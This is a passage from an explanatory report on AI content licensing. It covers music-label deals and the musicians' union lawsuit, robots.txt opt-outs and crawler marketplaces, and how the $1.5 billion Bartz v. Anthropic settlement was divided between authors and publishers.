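Warner said that the Suno deal would give artists and songwriters "full control over whether and how" AI-generated music uses their names, likenesses, voices and compositions. The full promise, quoted in Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*, covers new music that the system produces and does not mention training on existing recordings. An artist could stop users from generating songs in her voice while Suno still trained on her albums. Similarly, Udio plans a service with tools for remixing and reimagining songs by artists who have opted in.

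Session musicians got even less. The American Federation of Musicians, the largest musicians' union in the United States, sued Universal and Warner on June 5, 2026. It alleges that the labels licensed recordings by its members without paying or crediting them, and it wants a share of the licence fees and the settlement money. Its case depends on Article 21(a) of the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, the union's contract with the labels. The article covers "new use", which means using a recording for a purpose the agreement does not otherwise cover.

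Universal does not dispute that AI training falls outside the rest of the agreement. It argues that Article 21(a) sets no rate of its own, as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit* explains. When a label licenses a recording for a film, for instance, the rate under the article comes from the union's film agreement. No union agreement covers AI, so Universal argues that there is no rate to apply and it owes nothing under the contract. The union's lawyer has conceded that no AI rate exists.

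The union has three main replies, which Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss* sets out:

- Article 21(a) also requires a label to notify the union of a new use, and this duty does not depend on a rate.
- The agreement already has rates for sampling, in which one song includes part of another recording, and these could at least serve as a reference.
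- When Universal and Warner sued in 2024, they argued that AI music would dilute the royalties of human artists, which makes it hard for them to argue now that the musicians are owed nothing.

The harm that AI music does to musicians is a good moral argument but a weak contractual one, since it does not establish what the labels agreed to pay. The argument about notice seems stronger. If a label had to notify the union only after both sides had agreed a rate, it could avoid negotiating one by keeping its licences secret. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians’ lawsuit*, Warner answers that it has no duty to notify anyone where no union agreement covers the use. It also accuses the union of trying to get from a judge what it should win in negotiations.

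Judge Edgardo Ramos asked the labels why they should not pay the people who made the music. Universal's lawyer agreed with his summary of its position, which was that the musicians may be entitled to something but the two sides have to work out how much. Warner's lawyer pointed out that the payments for video games were also negotiated after a dispute over whether existing terms applied.

The labels can reasonably argue from this history that the figure of zero is temporary. But the musicians are bargaining after the sale, when a right to negotiate is worth less than it would have been before Warner signed. They can withhold their work on future recordings, but Suno is already training on old ones.

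Houghton (2026) writes in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* that labels keep all the proceeds of such deals, but the evidence does not establish this. The labels have not claimed to have paid the session musicians, but Universal says its licences ensure that artists and songwriters are compensated, and nobody outside the deals knows how much featured artists receive. An average pass-through share could also mislead, because it can hide performers who receive nothing. If a label passed 25 percent of a fee to the featured artist and nothing to the four session musicians on the track, the pass-through share would still be 25 percent.

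### Why the shares stay secret

The union complains that the labels have refused to say which recordings they licensed. A musician who does not know whether Suno has her work cannot tell what she might be owed. Houghton notes that court-ordered disclosure could reveal the contracts, but Judge Ramos has paused it while he considers whether to dismiss the case.

Even other record labels have trouble seeing the terms. Universal and Sony asked for Warner's agreement with Suno in their own lawsuit, and Suno opposed the request, according to Music In Africa's *Suno opposes disclosure of Warner Music deal in AI copyright case*. An AI company has a legitimate commercial interest in keeping such a contract private, since another label could use the price as a minimum for its own deal. That interest does not prevent a label from telling each musician which of her recordings it licensed and how it calculated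 her payment.

Part of the payment may also take a form that is hard to divide. News Corp receives credits for OpenAI's services as well as cash. Houghton writes that the record labels' settlements have brought them equity stakes in AI companies, which may be worth a great deal or nothing when they are sold. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes Yelp's new deal with OpenAI, which includes a button that brings Yelp customers by letting people request quotes from businesses such as plumbers. A contract that entitles a creator to part of the "licence fees" may give her no claim on any of these. The pass-through share, which counts only money, can therefore overstate how much of the total payment reaches creators.

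Rob Kelly, who tracks 99 licensing deals and once ran a magazine publisher's licensing business, told The Media Copilot that publishers' licensing income is "gravy, highly profitable." News Corp's deal brings in about $50 million a year, which Kelly argues could exceed the profit of most of its publications. News Corp paid to produce the articles, and many of its publications may need the money. Intermediaries often justify their cut by pointing to their costs, but if the extra cost of licensing is as low as Kelly thinks, publishers could share much more of the fee without losing money on the sale. Le Monde, the French newspaper, gives its journalists 25 percent.

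### New terms in late 2026

Some newer offers mention the creator. In November 2026 the AI music company Sonilo announced a licence with Symphonic, a distributor of independent artists' music, that promises artists compensation for training. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) points out that questions remain about royalties, consent and creative control. If a deal promises compensation but publishes no rate, artists have little to compare with other offers.

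The musicians' union wants to put such terms in a contract. On October 20 it launched its Human Made, Human Paid campaign, ahead of talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records that were due to resume in November. It is asking for the right to approve or refuse AI training, for transparent credit, and for payment both when AI systems use the music and when labels license it, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026). The right to refuse would change the most, because a label would have to settle terms with its musicians before selling a licence, as HarperCollins did with its authors. It would also be hard to apply to old recordings. A track with twenty players might need twenty permissions, and one refusal could block payment to the other nineteen. Letting the union agree on behalf of all twenty would solve this problem but take the decision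 away from the individual musicians.

By Kelly's count, training is the emphasis of roughly 40 to 50 percent of licensing deals now, whereas the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included it. More of the money is going to systems that fetch an article when a user asks a question. These systems can record every page they fetch, so a publisher could pay the writers whose work was used instead of dividing a lump sum by its own rule. The writer's contract still determines whether the publisher has to share that record or the money.

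## Crawler permissions and content marketplaces

A website can charge AI companies for its pages only if it can also block them. Most sites that try to block them use an opt-out signal, a machine-readable notice that AI companies may not use the content. Sites usually put this notice in a small text file called robots.txt.

### What happens when a crawler arrives

AI companies gather web pages with crawlers, programs that visit sites and download what they find. A well-behaved crawler works in this order:

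1. It requests the site's robots.txt file before anything else.
2. It looks for its own name there. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to collect training data and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page when somebody asks a question.
3. It reads the rule under that name. "Disallow: /" closes the whole site to it, while "Disallow: /secret/" closes one folder.
4. It stays out of the closed pages and downloads the rest.

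Nothing forces a crawler to obey a site's permissions. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) set up their own test sites and found that the crawlers of most large AI companies obeyed, including GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, but that ByteDance's did not.

Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that 30 percent of AI scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 ignored robots.txt, according to TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers. For ChatGPT-User the figure was 42 percent. Part of this reflects a dispute over which visits robots.txt covers. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* reports that OpenAI states in its documentation that the rules "may not apply" when a person's question triggered the visit, while Anthropic states that all its bots comply. TollBit, which has a commercial interest in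 the problem, counts every request for a page that robots.txt disallows as a violation. Its *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* gives about 1.9 billion violations in 22 billion scrapes for the first half of 2026, or 9 percent, though TollBit may not have counted the two periods in the same way.

Withdrawing permission should work best for pages that a chatbot fetches at a user's request, but OpenAI reserves the right to ignore robots.txt for these fetches.

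### The file belongs to the site

Our nonfiction writer cannot add a line to Reddit's robots.txt, because only Reddit can edit the file, and its rule covers every post on the site. A freelance journalist likewise cannot edit a newspaper's file. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked competitors' because of licensing agreements. The file therefore reflects the publisher's commercial choice, and a freelancer at one of these papers who objected to OpenAI in particular would still have their articles open to its crawlers.

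Even people with their own websites seldom write the file. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites. Between 0.7 and 3.8 percent opted out, depending on the country. Lawenda matched the files against the standard templates of web platforms and hosting companies to tell who had made the choice. Platform and hosting defaults produced 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 percent of the Slovak ones, but only 15 to 20 percent in the other three countries. The opt-out appeared on 60 to 95 percent of a company's sites when the company turned it on by default, but on at most 2.1 percent when owners had to switch it on themselves. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent".

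The other 98 percent may still mind. Of the 203 professional artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. Many wanted to use it once they knew what it did, but they often lacked the technical means. A protective default comes closer to their wishes than a setting they never find. It works less well for a writer who wants AI systems to use her work, particularly if nobody has told her about the default.

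Who made the decision also matters in law. The European Union lets companies mine text they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved that use in machine-readable form. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. But the owner of a site often isn't the rightholder, and an AI company could argue that a line a shop platform wrote for thousands of customers doesn't express any author's decision.

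### Signals that travel with the work

A robots.txt rule applies only to the site that posts it. If our writer closes her own site to crawlers and a reader pastes her essay into a forum, the forum's file governs the copy. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that a rightholder cannot opt out every copy of a work, or opt out of every AI system. In an audit of AI models and Canadian news by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), the models covered paywalled stories almost as often as free ones, 64 percent against 70 percent, mostly because they found free versions elsewhere. Some of those versions may have been other outlets' reports of the same event, which an opt-out by the first newspaper could not have covered.

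The alternative is to attach the signal to the work itself, as metadata inside an image or document. The signal can then travel with the file, and it can allow some uses but not others. However, *Content ARCs* (2025) points out that metadata does not reliably survive when a file passes from one service to another. Metadata is also lost when someone copies text out of a document and pastes it elsewhere.

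The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a vocabulary that would suit both kinds of signal. The group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, and had removed many of the contentious terms by March 2026, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). The August 19, 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still carries a notice that it does not reflect consensus. It has only two categories, AI training and search. A chatbot's summary of a page falls under neither, so an author could not use the vocabulary to refuse such summaries.

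Two of the draft's rules matter for people who don't run the website. If two signals conflict, the refusal wins, so an author's refusal inside a file would override the website's permission. But a contract that permits the use probably overrides both signals. Reddit's user agreement already lets it license our writer's posts, so under these rules a refusal attached to one would probably not stop Google from using the post.

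Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets publishers go beyond allowing or blocking crawlers and state machine-readable licence terms. The RSL Collective (2025), the nonprofit behind it, made version 1.0 official in December 2025. The collective also offers to negotiate jointly for publishers and creators. Membership is free and non-exclusive, so members can leave easily, but large members can also sell separately, which weakens the collective's bargaining power.

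Stack Overflow's chief executive endorsed the RSL standard as a way to ensure that "human creators" get recognition and respect. The company had earlier restored answers that contributors deleted to protest its partnership with OpenAI. RSL lets Stack Overflow state its terms, but its contributors still have no way to state their own.

### Who counts and who sets the price

Several companies now offer to block crawlers for websites and sell exceptions. The largest, Cloudflare, carries traffic for more than 20 percent of the web, so it can stop crawlers before they reach a site. PPC Land's *Cloudflare stops charging AI per crawl and starts paying per answer* (2026) describes Pay Per Crawl, which Cloudflare launched in July 2025. Site owners chose whether to allow each crawler for free, block it or charge it, and set one price for the whole domain. Crawlers that had to pay received the web's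 long-neglected "402 Payment Required" message, and Cloudflare handled the sale.

TollBit works in a similar way. It sends AI bots to a paywall, where the website sets the rates, and it charges websites nothing. Websites could still receive less than AI companies spend through TollBit if it charges those companies a fee.

ProRata takes a 50 percent cut, according to Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly research group (*Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power*, The Capitol Forum, 2026). Radsch compares cuts of 30 percent and more to the app stores' charges, which she regards as monopoly profits. The comparison is a little unfair to ProRata, which runs its own answer engine and plans to share the advertising revenue. Its half has to pay for that engine as well as the brokerage. Microsoft also buys content for its own AI systems, and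 its marketplace opened with eight invited publishers, according to Price's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026).

In July 2026 Cloudflare began to replace Pay Per Crawl with Pay Per Use. Conroy, writing for Cloudflare in *Making AI search smarter*, explains that a crawler might fetch a page once and an AI system might then cite it in thousands of answers. A page crawled once that contributes to 10,000 answers would earn one cent if the price were one cent per crawl, but a dollar if it were a hundredth of a cent per answer.

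Paying for use is fairer in principle, but it changes who controls the numbers:

| Programme | What earns a payment | Who sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| TollBit | A crawler's access to a page | The website |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | A crawler's access to a page | The website |
| Ceramic.ai, through Cloudflare's Pay Per Use | An appearance in Ceramic's search results | Ceramic brings its own payment model |
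| Google's pilot | A "significant" contribution to an AI answer | Google |

A site can count crawls in its own records, but only the AI company knows how often a page contributed to an answer. Ceramic promises to report which queries led to which pages, and Cloudflare calls the whole arrangement an experiment.

Google's programme gives publishers much less to check. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google has approached at least dozens of publishers for an "AI contribution pilot". The pilot pays publishers when Google judges that their content contributed meaningfully to an answer in Gemini or in its search engine's AI features. Publishers see a monthly sum but not how Google calculated it, and they can leave at any time. Google says the pilot is an early test of how best to reward good content.

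The lack of detail affects writers as well as publishers. Suppose a local newspaper receives $800 for a month and wants to give half to the journalists whose articles earned it. The paper can't tell from the monthly sum which articles those were, so it would have to divide the $400 by some other rule, such as the number of articles each journalist wrote.

### Three tiers and a double bind

The most detailed account of this market is *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths* (2026), which Radsch and Karina Montoya wrote for the Open Markets Institute after more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups. They divide the market into three tiers: direct deals between AI companies and well-known publishers at the top, marketplaces in the middle, and everyone else at the bottom. Radsch's Brookings summary, *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content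 licensing market* (2026), places local newspapers, minority-language media and individual journalists and creators in the bottom tier and describes them as "effectively absent" from the market.

Even top-tier publishers, those with deals, have been disappointed in their hope that chatbots would send them readers. At first they did better than others, but Radsch writes that by the end of 2025 this "deal premium" had "essentially evaporated". The click-through rate is the share of users who follow a link from an AI tool to a site. According to TollBit, it fell from 8.8 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33 percent in the fourth for sites with deals, and from 0.8 percent in the second quarter to 0.27 percent for sites without them.

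The gap shrank from about eight percentage points to one, but "evaporated" is too strong, because sites with deals still had a rate five times as high as sites without them. The deals may not explain that remaining advantage, since AI companies mostly sign famous publishers, whose links people might click anyway. Either way, a publisher that accepted a lower fee in the hope of visitors probably made a poor bargain.

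Radsch's main argument is that publishers face a double bind. AI answers take away their readers, which pushes publishers to license their content, but the companies that provide the answers, including Google and Microsoft, increasingly run the licensing too.

Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. In a randomised experiment with 1,065 people, which PPC Land describes, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen used a browser extension to hide Google's AI summaries from some users. On searches that would have produced a summary, hiding it raised clicks to outside websites from 0.37 to 0.62 per search. Blocking Google's crawler also hurts a site's visibility in search, because Google uses the same crawler for search and AI. Sites can refuse some AI uses by naming Google-Extended in robots.txt, but no separate crawler uses that name, so a site that doubts Google is complying has no separate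 crawler to block.

The second half is more of a forecast. Microsoft's marketplace began with eight publishers and Google's programme is a pilot, while the large publicly known payments come from direct deals. Start-ups such as TollBit offer another route, although Radsch warns that the big technology companies could buy them. Cloudflare fits the pattern only loosely because it does not compete with publishers for readers, but nearly 80 percent of leading AI companies are its customers, so it has reasons to please both sides.

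### Measurement and control, but for whom?

The marketplaces reply that publishers used to have neither information nor a way to enforce a refusal. Writing for Cloudflare, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear argue in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that a publisher can now see which companies want its pages, which pages they want most and how few visitors they send back. They say the publisher can then block those companies and use this information to negotiate.

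For publishers, much of this is convincing. Radsch, a critic, accepts that the analytics and control are meaningful improvements. Liu and colleagues found that blocking at the network level protects a site better than robots.txt. However, the services they tested missed some crawlers and could not stop Google or Meta from training on a site's content. The claim that control led to better deals is weaker. Weiss and colleagues point to more than 50 agreements since 2023, but that period starts about two years before Cloudflare changed its defaults. They also concede that licensing is unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost.

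A blogger with her own domain gets the same tools but has hardly any leverage because of the data externality. Evasion also limits what she can charge. Scraping services charge AI developers up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages (TollBit, 2026), or just over two cents a page, so a company willing to take the legal risk has little reason to pay her more. If she has 200 posts and one crawler pays two cents for each of them every month, she earns $48 a year.

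People who write on someone else's site get neither the tools to control AI crawlers nor the money from them. In 2025 Cloudflare promised to block AI crawlers "unless they pay creators for their content". But the system pays whoever controls the domain, so the "creator" paid for a forum post is the forum's owner. A marketplace could pass this money on to the writers only if the site recorded who wrote what and agreed to share the payment.

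Created by Humans comes closer to serving individuals, because authors join it directly and license their own books, provided they hold the AI rights. It spent six to nine months on its legal agreement and worked with the Authors Guild, according to Publishers Weekly's *Created by Humans Launches AI Rights Platform for Authors* (2025). Authors therefore give the platform a much clearer mandate than Reddit users give Reddit.

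The platform also needs a large catalogue before AI companies have much reason to deal with it. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says in *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (Stanford Law School, 2026) that the market for training licences is still largely limited to high-profile news sources and companies such as Getty Images that can aggregate a great deal of content. Created by Humans would have to become such an aggregator, and its authors would then depend on how it divides the money.

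## How the $1.5 billion Anthropic book settlement was divided

Most licence fees pass from AI company to publisher to author under confidential contracts. By contrast, court records for the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* show the total, the deductions and the rule for dividing the rest.

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that pirating them was not. He then allowed the three to represent everyone who held rights in eligible books from two pirate collections, LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic settled before trial.

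The settlement therefore compensates owners for piracy, not for training. It covers only past conduct, and the court-authorised *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC Notice* states that owners keep any claims over what AI systems produce. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that the ruling on training applies only to the three named authors, so others could still contest it.

### One book, two owners

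Judge Alsup included both legal and beneficial owners in the class, so it covers publishers as well as authors. Under copyright law, when an author grants a publisher the exclusive right to publish her book in return for royalties, the publisher becomes the legal owner of that right. The author becomes its beneficial owner, since she still earns money from its use. If the contract ends and the rights revert to her, she is the legal owner again.

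The lawyers for the class are also intermediaries, and their mandate is unusually broad because they act for every owner who does not opt out, including people who have never heard of the case. Owners submitted only 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works, or about 0.4 percent of eligible works.

A judge has to approve what the lawyers agree to. Judge Alsup postponed approval in September 2025 over concerns that the lawyers would force a deal "down the throat of authors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*. Two weeks later the lawyers returned with a plan for dividing the money, and he gave preliminary approval. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. She found that the settlement treats class members equitably relative to each other and overruled all 53 objections, according to *Bartz v Anthropic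 Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026).

### From registration to payment

Suppose that our nonfiction writer's HarperCollins book was in one of the pirate collections. Her payment depends on six steps:

1. **Registration.** Somebody, usually the publisher, must have registered the book with the US Copyright Office within three months of publication. Later registration also counts if it came within five years of publication and before August 10, 2022, the later of Anthropic's two download dates.
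2. **The Works List.** The book must appear on the final list of 482,460 eligible works. Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies, so most of them earn their owners nothing.
3. **The claim.** The writer and HarperCollins each had until March 30, 2026 to file a form. Each could accept the default split or name another percentage and give a basis for it in the contract.
4. **The comparison.** In early September the settlement administrator told claimants who else had claimed each book and what percentage they wanted. The writer confirms or changes her own figure in an online portal.
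5. **The dispute.** If the percentages conflict, the two sides have 60 days to agree, after which the administrator tries to broker a solution. If that fails, a court-appointed special master decides.
6. **The payment.** Claimants had until November 20 to object to the list of works due for payment. Payments on undisputed works were due to start in the week of November 23.

If the writer missed the deadline but HarperCollins filed a claim that named her, she may still receive her share. But she cannot challenge a split the other claimants have already set, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ*, and she forfeits the money if the administrator cannot reach her.

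Claimants filed for 440,490 works, or 91.3 percent, when about 10 percent is typical of class actions. Publishers probably helped raise the rate. The major ones gave the administrator their authors' contact details, and some filed for their whole list, as UC Press said it would in *Anthropic Settlement*. The 91.3 percent is a share of works, although Veltman reports that Anthropic's deputy general counsel told NPR that over 91 percent of authors and publishers had claimed their share. A book counts as claimed even if only its publisher filed, so the share of authors who filed could be much lower.

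### What reaches the author

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from a blog that warns writers about scams, gives a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan:

Anthropic paid $1.5 billion. Of that, $101.6 million went to lawyers' fees, $2.6 million to lawyers' expenses, and $45,000 to the three named authors, while $18.2 million was reserved for administration. This left $1.3775 billion, or about $3,127 for each of the 440,490 works.

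The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million, but the judge awarded them less, which added about $195 to the payment for each work. She also reduced the awards to the three authors who brought the case, from $50,000 to $15,000 each.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion comes to about $3,405 per claimed work, so lawyers and administration take about 8 percent before authors and publishers divide anything. The author's share then depends on who owns the rights:

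| Author's position | Author's percentage | Total payment | Part due in the first instalment | Pass-through share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade book in print, default split | 50% | $1,564 | $1,102 | 46% |
| Rights reverted before August 10, 2022 | 100% | $3,127 | $2,204 | 92% |
| Textbook, if the publisher wins a 90% claim | 10% | $313 | $220 | 9% |

Two co-authors of a trade book in print would receive about $782 each. The first instalment is $2,203.56 a work, about 70 percent of the award, and the rest will follow once Anthropic pays its last $450 million. That payment was due by September 2027, but Anthropic listed on the stock market in mid-November 2026, and the settlement requires payment within 30 days of a listing. The final total may be slightly higher than in the table, because the fund earns interest.

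### Why the publisher gets half

By default, the author and publisher of a trade or university press book each get half of the payment unless someone proves a different split. This default follows a common clause in contracts for these books, under which the two share equally whatever they recover from an infringer. If both accept the default, neither has to produce the contract. With only $1,564 at stake on each side, a few hours of a lawyer's time could cost more than an author would gain by arguing.

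The main writers' organisations backed this arrangement. *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025), by Lieff Cabraser, one of the class's law firms, describes a joint declaration in which the Authors Guild, Romance Writers of America and others supported an optional even split as normal industry practice. The Guild had objected to the same split in HarperCollins's licensing deal, but the two positions are consistent because authors had kept the AI licensing rights that HarperCollins wanted to sell, whereas the piracy infringed a right that the publisher already held.

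Many authors still resent the 50 percent split with publishers because they feel that piracy and AI training hurt them most. Writer Beware calls the figure "somewhat arbitrary". Publishers with many titles also receive large sums. Bloomsbury announced that 14,087 of its titles were on the settlement list, and Writer Beware put its share at $21.1 million, based on an estimated $1,500 per title.

Three authors brought the case, though publishers contributed to the result. The Association of American Publishers (AAP) says preliminary approval would not have been possible without the "tremendous efforts" of publishers and their lawyers, alongside those of authors and class counsel. Even so, Bloomsbury's work on the case probably cost far less than $21 million.

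Cost may be the wrong test of capture, however, because a publisher that holds the infringed right is claiming its own compensation as well as acting for the author. Its half is therefore not money meant for the author. The objection that publishers had too much bargaining power when authors signed their contracts would apply equally to book royalties. For trade books, stronger evidence of capture would be publishers claiming more than their contracts gave them.

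An author's main alternative was to opt out of the settlement. ClaimsHero recruits authors to bring their individual claims together in lawsuits against AI companies. It and its law firms take 35 percent of any recovery plus expenses, according to *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (Strauss, 2026). A sole owner would have to win about $4,800 a book, before expenses, to keep $3,127. A jury could award far more, up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, but the owner could also wait years and lose.

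### Claims on the author's share

When the portal opened in September 2026, many authors found that someone else had claimed part of their money. Victoria Strauss, who writes for Writer Beware, collected their reports. Authors named more than two dozen publishers and imprints that had claimed 50 or 100 percent of the payment for books whose rights had reverted to the author, and one author had found 16 such books. Another list included twelve publishers, four of them university presses, that had claimed 100 percent of the payment for books still in print. Neither the court nor the special master had ruled on these reports.

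Some of the claims on reverted books may be valid. If the rights reverted after August 10, 2022, the publisher still owned them when Anthropic downloaded the book and may be entitled to half. The publisher may also still hold the rights to an old book that is out of print, because many contracts return them only if the author asks.

Other claims were wrong. The novelist April Henry uploaded proof that the rights to one of her books had reverted to her, and the portal then credited her with the whole award. She did not believe HarperCollins had meant to cheat her, according to The Next Web's *Authors say publishers want a cut of Anthropic's payout, the NYT reports*. HarperCollins declined to comment.

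The claims for 100 percent of books in print also look mostly like mistakes. Kensington's chief executive told Strauss that the company had not intended to claim everything, and three other publishers gave authors a similar answer. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) reports that several publishers told the administrator they had selected 100 percent instead of the default, and that the administrator began correcting their claims. A deliberate overclaim would have made little sense, because any author who had claimed half would see the conflict, and the publisher's own payment would stop until they resolved it. Strauss wondered whether a fault in the claims system or in publishers' bulk filings had caused the errors.

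Literary agents also appeared in the portal, with claims of 15 to 25 percent. Strauss first heard of six agencies and eventually listed fourteen. The Guild believes that agents own no rights in the books they sell and cannot claim from the fund, although an author's contract with her agent might still entitle the agent to a commission. Several agencies said they had never meant to claim anything. Michael Bourret of Dystel, Goderich & Bourret told Strauss that his agency had submitted no claims and was "rather shocked" to find itself on her list. Another agent suggested that publishers had copied the payee from their contracts, which normally send an author's income through the agency.

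A publisher's false claim can cost an author money even when it is an innocent mistake. The author has to notice the claim and, if the publisher does not withdraw it, find a reversion letter that may be decades old. The Guild advises authors without a letter to upload a signed statement that they believe the rights reverted. Strauss, who had a claim of her own, found that corrections often failed to appear in the portal, and authors entered them repeatedly. The trade newsletter Publishers Lunch later reported that staff had to review each correction by hand. Authors who corrected errors after November 2 also had to wait longer for their money, because any work updated after that date was left out of the first distribution.

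A dispute over one title delays a tiny part of the payment to a publisher with 5,000 titles on the list, but it delays the whole payment to an author with only one. Some authors received an offer to buy their claims for up to $1,500 a book in cash. An author whose rights had reverted to her would give up more than half her award by accepting.

### No default for textbooks

The settlement's default split does not cover "education works", and this has caused the most serious disagreement. Textbook contracts often transfer the whole copyright to the publisher, and very few include terms for dividing money from an infringement case. Many educational publishers therefore apply the royalty rate. If the author earns 10 percent on sales, the publisher claims 90 percent of the settlement money.

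The royalty rate seems a poor guide to what the parties would have agreed to. A publisher keeps 90 percent of sales revenue partly because it has to print, store and sell the books, and it has no such costs when Anthropic pays for piracy. But it did invest in editing and production before publication, and a textbook may owe more to that work than a novel does. The publisher also owns the whole copyright, so it can argue that the author is entitled only to what the contract promises her.

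The Textbook and Academic Authors Association (TAA), a nonprofit with some 4,000 members, wrote to the court in late October. Its executive director, Kim Pawlak, said that publishers were in many cases claiming 85 to 95 percent of the payment for a work, which would leave the author about $156 to $469. She also complained that the portal was full of faults and that many authors lacked old contracts or could not afford a lawyer (Albanese, 2026, *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process*). Pawlak estimates that educational authors make up roughly a quarter of the class.

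These allegations come from an organisation that represents authors, one side of the dispute. About three dozen claimants had asked it for help, and the court had not ruled on the letter when PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026) summarised it. Strauss heard from authors that Wiley and Pearson were claiming 75 to 90 percent, which supports the letter's percentages but does not show that the claims are improper. Judge Martínez-Olguín's finding of equal treatment does not settle whether they are proper either, because she approved a plan that left textbook splits to the contracts, and authors did not see what their publishers were claiming until September.

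Pawlak's point about unequal resources is convincing however the contracts are interpreted. An author who raised their share from 10 percent to 50 percent would gain about $1,251, probably less than a lawyer would cost. A publisher defending the same difference on 1,000 titles would have $1.25 million at stake and could reuse the same argument for most of them. Trade authors avoid this imbalance because the default split gives them half without a dispute.

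An author's share can therefore depend more on how a book is classified than on what it contains. Amy Lupold Bair, who has written two *For Dummies* guides for Wiley, complained that her publisher, which she did not name, wanted her to get only 10 percent. Another *For Dummies* author, commenting on Strauss's post, quoted Wiley as saying that the series counted as educational because of its "instructive nature" and the company's editorial investment. The author objected that ordinary bookshops sell these guides. But the settlement defines an education work by whether its publisher specialises in material for students and professionals, so Wiley can argue that the guides qualify wherever they are sold.

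Macmillan has since reduced its claim on educational works to 50 percent, as TAA's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Next Steps* (2026) reports. The decision does not bind other publishers, but it weakens any argument that an even split would not work for textbooks.

TAA also asked the court in December 2025 to make the publisher Sage retract an incorrect email to its authors about the settlement, and withdrew the request once Sage agreed to send a new email, according to Publishers Weekly's *Sage Publishing Agrees to Send New Email to Authors*.

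### Books that nobody registered

Authors whose publishers never registered their books had no share of the settlement. The Authors Guild's *Survey Results Detail Publishers' Failure to Register Authors' Copyrights* covers more than 500 authors and 1,400 books. Authors said that for 54 percent of the books, their contracts required the publisher to register the copyright. They also reported on publishers' compliance for 864 books, and said the publisher had not complied for 804 of them, or 93 percent.

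That figure is weak evidence about publishers in general, because authors who had lost money were the most likely to respond. The Guild acknowledges this and adds that the survey does not prove a breach of contract in any individual case. The survey also does not establish how many of the books Anthropic had downloaded. But authors named nearly 400 imprints, which suggests that the problem extends beyond a few careless publishers.

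The failure to register looks more like neglect than capture. A publisher that forgot to register a trade book in print lost its own $1,564 along with the author's. But the publisher had a weaker incentive to register than the author did. Registering every title takes time and money, and until this settlement a publisher had little reason to expect a payment for most of them. An author who relied on the publisher's promise to register did not share in the savings and may now have to sue for breach of contract to recover anything.

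Macmillan has offered to compensate authors for awards they lost because it failed to register their books. The offer is hard to carry out because Macmillan has to establish whether Anthropic downloaded each book, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* notes that, as far as its author knows, only one of the two pirate collections is publicly available.

In a statement first published on September 18, the Guild, TAA and other writers' groups urged publishers to go further by giving up claims on long out-of-print books, even where the rights had never reverted, and by using part of their settlement money to pay authors whose works were unregistered. Publishers have no legal duty to give up those claims, and only some contracts would require them to pay those authors.

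### The first payments

Bloomsbury announced on December 7 that it had received £7.2 million ($9.3 million), according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). Half of the first instalment on all 14,087 of its listed titles would have been about $15.5 million. Bloomsbury received about 60 percent of that, which would match an even split on roughly 8,400 titles. Bloomsbury did not explain the difference, which could reflect disputes, reverted rights or books that nobody claimed.

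The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website gives no count of works still in dispute on its home page, but says they will be included in a later distribution once the claimants agree or the special master decides. The Guild expected disputes caused by errors, or by two publishers claiming the same share, to clear in December, and it will represent its members before the special master in any other disagreements that remain. TAA's guidance of November 18 warns that when an author and publisher cannot agree, their claim goes to the special master only if somebody asks, and that the procedure for deciding these cases was not yet final.

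## Collecting societies and licences set by law

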